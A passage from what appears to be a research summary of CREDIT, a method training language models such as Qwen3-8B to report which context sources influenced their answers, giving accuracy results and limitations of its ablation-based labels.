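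Results on longer texts are closer to ordinary context attribution. On passages written to argue for a wrong answer, which were not used in training, CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84. When two pieces of information pointed to different answers, balanced accuracy rose from 0.64 to 0.75. Training on user suggestions alone made the model worse at recognising other sources, and its accuracy for tool outputs fell from 0.72 to 0.53.

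CREDIT's labels come from removing information, so it teaches a model to predict an ablation result and shares ablation's blind spots. If two passages state the same answer, both would count as non-influential, and the line counted as correct would be "none". The tests with several pieces of information used only conflicting answers, so they don't show how a trained model handles duplicates. The trained models also have at most 14 billion parameters, and the questions have short answers. For high-stakes decisions, Zhou and colleagues recommend checking a model's statement by rerunning the model without each piece of information.
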